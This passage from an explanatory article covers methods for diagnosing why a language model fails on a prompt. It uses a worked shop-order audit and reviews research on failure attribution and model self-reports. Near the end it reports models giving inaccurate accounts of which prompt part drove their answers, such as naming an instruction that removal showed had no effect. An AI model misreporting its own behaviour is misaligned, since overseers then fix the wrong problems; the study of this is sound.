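Every later comparison relies on steps 1 to 3. Removing clues to the answer comes before repairing the prompt because those clues can hide the prompt's faults. If a model gets 95% of orders right by copying a printed figure, a better instruction can add at most 5 points and will look useless. The search for a missing capability comes late because it takes a lot of work and because a bad prompt can make a capable model fail.

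### When changing one thing at a time misleads

An auditor who tries one edit at a time, keeping each edit that raises the score and undoing the others, would misdiagnose both of the constructed prompts in this table.

| Prompt | Accuracy if both repairs are needed | Accuracy if either repair is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 20% |
| Clarified instruction | 20% | 90% |
| Older order deleted | 20% | 90% |
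| Both edits | 90% | 90% |

If the prompt works only after both repairs, the model misreads "total" even without the older order, and copies the older order even when "total" is clear. Neither edit helps alone, so the auditor undoes each one and wrongly concludes that neither the instruction nor the older order is at fault. If either repair alone fixes the prompt, the older order misleads the model only because "total" is vague. The auditor keeps whichever edit came first, sees no further gain from the other, and blames only one of the two faults.

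A crossed design avoids both mistakes by running all four prompts. Let y₀₀ be the accuracy with neither edit, y₁₀ with only the clarification, y₀₁ with only the deletion and y₁₁ with both. The main effect of an edit is its average effect with and without the other edit. For the clarification, that is

main effect = ½[(y₁₀ − y₀₀) + (y₁₁ − y₀₁)].

The interaction is how much the effect of one edit changes when the other is present:

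interaction = (y₁₁ − y₀₁) − (y₁₀ − y₀₀).

For both prompts in the table, each edit has a main effect of 35 points. The interaction is +70 for the prompt that needs both edits and −70 for the prompt that either edit can fix. Main effects alone don't distinguish the two prompts, so a report should also give the interaction or, better, all four scores.

### A group with a faulty prompt

Suppose the firm audits two groups of 100 orders, again with made-up numbers. Each order in group A has one discount and no printed amount due. The auditor runs each of these orders with four prompts.

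| | Original demonstrations | Discount demonstration added |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 20% | 70% |
| Clarified instruction | 45% | 92% |

The clarification adds 25 points with the original demonstrations and 22 with the discount demonstration, so its main effect is 23.5. The discount demonstration adds 50 points with the original instruction and 47 with the clarified one, so its main effect is 48.5. The interaction is 22 − 25 = −3. Together the edits add 72 points, 3 fewer than the sum of their separate gains, so each edit helps nearly as much with the other as without it.

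An interaction is harder to measure than a main effect. If all the marks were independent, the 95% interval for each main effect here would extend about 8 points either way, and the interval for the interaction would run from about −19 to 13. That rules out an interaction as large as 70 but not a moderate one. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effects would take four times as many orders.

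The sign of a small interaction can also depend on the scale. Gains are harder to make near 100%, so many statisticians use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), to allow for this. On that scale, the clarification adds 1.19 with the original demonstrations and 1.60 with the new one, so the interaction becomes positive, at +0.41. The auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results. Percentage points suit a firm that wants to know how many more orders will come out right.

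These numbers measure the effects of edits, and one edit can act on two causes. The new demonstration also shows what "total" means, so some of its 48.5 points may come from clarifying that word. The wrong answers to the original prompt can help separate the two causes.

With both repairs already in the prompt, deleting the older order raises accuracy from 92% to 97%. This is weak evidence that the deletion helps, because even if five orders went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong, the paired test gives p = 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.06. The auditor also tried the deletion only in the repaired prompt. Its effect in the original prompt could be much larger if the vague instruction led the model to use the older order.

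### Designs for more than two edits

Testing every combination of the three edits would settle that question. It takes eight prompts, or 800 runs for 100 orders, which many firms can afford. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) extends the idea to prompts whose parts each come in several versions. Three instructions, four sets of demonstrations and two contexts make 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 prompts. The model runs on all of them, and a regression jointly estimates the effects of the parts.

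Each added edit doubles the number of prompts, so at some point the auditor has to test a selection. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) did this for five changes to how a small language model is built and trained. Testing every combination would have taken 32 versions of the model, so the study used a balanced set of 16 and ran each one twice, with different random seeds. The largest gains mostly added up, though some smaller interactions appeared in both runs.

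The price of testing a selection is aliasing, which means that the chosen comparisons can't tell certain effects apart. Suppose the auditor runs only four of the eight shop prompts. Suppose also that the older order is harmless, and that the clarification and the demonstration work only together:

- clarification only: 20%
- demonstration only: 20%
- deletion only: 20%
- all three edits: 90%.

The estimated effect of the deletion is the average score with it minus the average score without it, or (20 + 90)/2 − (20 + 20)/2 = 35 points. The deletion actually does nothing, but it seems to help because its effect is aliased with the interaction between the other two edits in these four prompts.

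*TCARD* (2026) describes designs for screening many prompt components when each prompt contains exactly k of the p candidates. With n prompts, an evenly balanced design uses each component nk/p times and each pair together nk(k − 1)/(p(p − 1)) times. If each of 40 prompts contains five of 20 components, each component appears 10 times and each pair about twice. The balance keeps a component from always appearing with the same other component, but two appearances per pair are too few to measure an interaction. It is therefore sensible to use the screen to pick out two or three components, then test every combination of them.

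### A group that only looked strong

The orders in group B have two discounts to combine, and their text includes the printed amount due. With the original prompt, the model gets 95% of them right, compared with 20% for group A, whose orders have one discount and no printed amount. Because the groups differ in both ways, comparing them can't separate the effect of the extra discount from that of the printed amount, or show that the model is better at two discounts than at one.

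Deleting the printed figure from group B, as in the earlier tests for a copied cue, lowers accuracy to 12%. Clarifying the instruction, adding the discount demonstration and deleting the older order together raise it only to 15%. When the auditor then asks only for the discounted price and supplies the rule "Take off each discount in turn," the model gets 16% right.

With the rule in the prompt, choosing the wrong calculation is no longer a good explanation for the failures. Neither are tax and the other documents, because the isolated question leaves them out. The remaining explanation is that the model gets the calculation itself wrong. The 16 correct answers are still worth reading to check that they are valid. The model can't have reached them by adding the discounts, because that gives a price that is too low by p × d₁ × d₂, where p is the price of the goods and d₁ and d₂ are the discounts.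 If they are valid, the model can sometimes combine two discounts, but not reliably enough for a firm to depend on, since the 95% interval for its success rate is about 10% to 24%.

Here are both groups together.

| | Original prompt | Printed figures deleted | All prompt repairs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 20% | 97% |
| Group B | 95% | 12% | 15% |
| Pooled | 57.5% | 16% | 56% |

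In group A, a capable model had a faulty prompt, and in group B, the model was copying answers it couldn't calculate. The pooled score of 57.5% makes the model look mediocre at everything. The pooled score after the repairs is even more misleading because it is 1.5 points lower than at the start. A manager who saw only the totals might cancel the repairs, even though they raised the score from 20% to 97% on the orders the model can do.

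Li and colleagues, who traced a drop in reasoning scores to a missing stop signal, propose a general way to form such groups. They sort test items by the information the model has to use, the type of task, the operations needed and the form the answer must take. In mathematics, their model was weak on particular combinations of operations, and it did worse on several combinations than the effects of the pairs of operations within them would predict. Testing each operation separately could miss such a weakness, just as testing one discount at a time would miss the fault in group B.

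### Why a successful repair doesn't prove the cause

Restoring the printed figure to group B would raise accuracy from 12% back to 95%, far more than any other repair. But the missing figure isn't why the model fails to combine discounts. A repair can raise accuracy by bypassing a fault as well as by removing it.

An edit can also seem to work because of how the auditor chose the items. Suppose a model gets each order right half the time, and the auditor collects 50 orders that it has just failed. About 25 of them will come out right on the next run even if the edit has no effect. If the auditor runs the edited prompt on all the orders, including those that passed, about as many will go from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

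Trying many edits also produces false successes. If deleting the older order was the best of 20 edits, its 5-point gain would be unremarkable, because 20 useless edits to a prompt that succeeds 92% of the time have a 53% chance of producing at least one score of 97% or more.

To confirm a diagnosis, the auditor should stop changing the prompt, write down what the diagnosis predicts, and test it on orders that weren't used to find it. For group A, new orders with different prices and discounts should score close to 97%, perhaps a little lower because the auditor chose the repairs using the old orders. Putting the word "total" back should lower the score again. If it doesn't, something else in the repaired prompt raised the score.

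For group B, new orders with two discounts should still score about 15%. If the text prints a wrong figure, the model should often repeat it. If the weakness is in the arithmetic, a calculator should help a lot. If the model adds the discounts together, the auditor can also predict each wrong answer.

A repair should also beat a rewrite that isn't based on the diagnosis. *Semantic Feature Analysis*, which repairs agents' prompts from records of past runs, included such a control. A model read 20 failing and 10 passing runs and rewrote the prompt once. This single rewrite was competitive, although the full method did significantly better overall on held-out tasks. Someone who compared the full method only with the original prompt would credit the detailed diagnosis with gains that a single rewrite could also produce.

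The same system repairs a prompt only when the features it has found reliably predict which runs fail. The threshold is a cross-validated F1 score of 0.6, which combines the share of failures a rule catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The system also needs a separate check for defects that occur in every run, because comparing successes with failures can't reveal a fault that both share. For example, if every prompt in the shop audit contained the vague word "total", comparing good and bad answers wouldn't identify that word as a cause.

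### Asking another model to label the failure

Asking a model what went wrong takes one run, compared with hundreds for crossed designs and new test sets. In one version of this, called automated failure attribution, the model reads the record of an agent's work and names the faulty step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error ultimately makes the system fail. It reports that models do poorly when simply asked to find the step, and investigates whether they lack the ability or fail to express information they already encode. The definition allows only one faulty step per failure, so it would not fit a failure that two causes produced only in combination.

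*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested how far such labels can be trusted. In one set of records, from an agent playing a text game, each record had an error inserted at one of 30 steps. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 each found the step in 56–59% of the 311 records, compared with about 3% for random guessing. Labels this accurate are useful for deciding where to look first, but they are wrong too often to replace a test.

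Much higher benchmark scores came from shortcuts, so they were a poor basis for choosing a failure labeller. A simple word-based classifier that judged each step without seeing the task or the other steps found the error in all 311 records, because the inserted errors had recognisable wording. Models trained on the benchmark's labels reached 99.7–100%, but they relied on the fact that the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error. When Xu and Gao added reasoning after that point and left the error in place, the trained models lost 31–99 points, while the untrained ones lost at most 9.

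On another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the words of the current step each got 50.3% right. As in the shop audit, the pooled scores hid opposite results. The classifier did better on inserted errors (65.7% to 48.1%), while GPT-4.1 did better on errors that agents had made by themselves (54.5% to 20.0%). A firm's failures are errors its agents made by themselves, so a good score on inserted errors may not predict well how a labeller will do on them.

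Other systems label the type of error instead of the step. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers*, sorted errors into 15 types, such as wrong format, repeated text and faulty reasoning. GPT-4 matched the human label 72.4% of the time, and a small model trained for the job matched it 83.6%. These labels describe what is wrong with an answer but not what caused it. The 100.00 in the first shop order would probably get the same label whether it came from the instruction, the demonstrations or a copied number. The method also gives each answer only one label, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't account for errors that occur together.

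*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has models explain each failure and propose a better action, then uses GPT-5.1 to score the explanations. Explanations score higher when they agree with human judgments and propose reasonable actions. Using a different judge hardly changed the ranking of models. But a reasonable proposal can still fail when someone tries it.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) describes a way to test a model's proposal about which step was faulty. The system runs again from that step with a change that should prevent the failure. An auditor can likewise treat any label as a suggestion for the next edit to try.

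### Asking the model which part of the prompt mattered

The auditor can also ask the failing model which part of the prompt mattered most. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) measured how well models answer such questions by comparing their answers with their behavior. In one task, the researchers split a prompt into three parts, removed each in turn, and recorded which removal changed the model's answer most often. They then asked the model which part mattered most.

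Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.812 on this task, where 1 is perfect. Some of that score could come from guessing, because the figure doesn't subtract what a fixed guess would score. The scoring is also lenient. When several removals tied, the researchers accepted any of the tied parts, and if no removal changed the answer, they counted every choice as correct. By default, they ran each shortened prompt only once.

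For a fairer comparison across nine kinds of question, Zeng and colleagues calculated

skill = score − score of the best fixed guess.

The best of 18 models reached only +0.147. This looks worse than it is against the researchers' ceiling of +1, because a model can gain at most 0.20 where a fixed guess already scores 0.80. Even so, the models' answers contained only modest information about their own behaviour on particular prompts.

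A model can misreport which part of a prompt most affected its answer. In one case, a prompt asked how many hours two people need for a 360-piece puzzle if one places four pieces a minute and the other places two. It also told the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Opus 4.7 gave the correct answer, 1, in all five runs. It later named the instruction to give a smaller number as the part that mattered most, but removing that instruction changed none of the five answers. Removing the request for hours changed all five, and four of them became 60, the time in minutes.

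In the other case, a problem implied that a man weighed 498 pounds, and an added note gave his recorded weight as 497. The note changed GPT-5.5's final answer in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that the note would make no difference.

The puzzle also shows why even an accurate report may not identify a fault. The request for hours influenced the answer most, but nothing was wrong with that request. Removing it changed the task, because 60 minutes is a sensible reply when the prompt doesn't ask for hours.

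Models also did not consistently predict their own behaviour better than other models did. After training on such questions, a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than Llama could, although in another pair of models, self-prediction was better. An auditor may therefore do just as well by asking a stronger model about a weaker one as by asking the weaker model about itself.

In the experiment most relevant to an auditor, a model graded answers using deliberately ambiguous criteria, and Claude Opus 4.6 revised the criteria over five rounds. Opus received either the grader's results on ten examples per round or the grader's self-reports of how it had made its decisions. On 75 new examples, the final criteria based on self-reports did worse than those based on results for every grader without special training. The self-reports cited conflicts between criteria that hadn't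 affected the grading, so Opus fixed the wrong problems.

Training graders to describe their own behaviour reversed this in all three model families, but only after the researchers picked the one of 13 kinds of training that most favoured self-reports. That choice probably exaggerates the benefit. For one family, GPT-OSS-20B, the average over all 13 also favoured self-reports. In a worked example with that model, training lowered the grading error with self-reports from 0.813 to 0.613, but the untrained model with ordinary results had the lowest error, 0.427.

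Newer models may describe themselves better, but for now a self-report is an easy source of ideas. If the shop model's self-report names the older order as the cause, the auditor can delete that order and count the correct answers, just as they would if a colleague had suggested it.

### Recording the diagnosis

The table shows what to record for the most common patterns of results. Except where noted, its entries apply when the edits are valid and the differences exceed random variation.

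| Results | Diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer marks correct outputs wrong | Scoring error | Fix the scorer and rescore every output |
| Answers vary as much between identical runs as after any edit | Random variation | Run more items and report the success rate |
| A clarification helps and a control sentence doesn't | Unclear instruction | Keep the clarification and test it on new items |
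| A demonstration of the missing operation helps and another of the old kind doesn't | Misleading demonstrations | Replace or add demonstrations |
| Deleting a passage helps, and so does replacing it with neutral text of equal length | Distractor | Remove the passage or say what it is for |
| The isolated step keeps failing after a thorough search for a success | Missing capability | Use a tool or another model |
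| Correct answers turn wrong when a clue disappears | Lost shortcut | Find out why the model fails without the clue |
| Two or more repairs help, separately or only together | Mixed | Report the score for every combination |
| The remaining causes predict the same results, or the interval is too wide to choose between them | Unresolved | Name the test that would separate them |

A diagnosis of "mixed" should name each cause and the evidence for it, or the label becomes a way to avoid choosing. "Unresolved" can apply to one part of a diagnosis while the rest is well supported. This short form, filled in for the two groups of orders, uses both labels.

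| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 orders with one discount, no printed figure | 100 orders with two discounts, printed figure deleted |
| Model and settings | Version, date, reasoning setting, tools | The same |
| Accuracy before and after prompt repairs | 20% and 97% | 12% and 15% |
| Main evidence | Clarification and discount demonstration each help, with little interaction | Accuracy was 95% with the printed figure, and is 16% on the isolated step with its rule supplied |
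| Diagnosis | Mixed: unclear instruction and demonstrations without a discount | Missing capability, hidden until now by copying |
| Unresolved | Whether the older order did any harm | Whether a calculator would be enough |
| Test on new orders | Not yet run, so the diagnosis is provisional | Not yet run, so the diagnosis is provisional |
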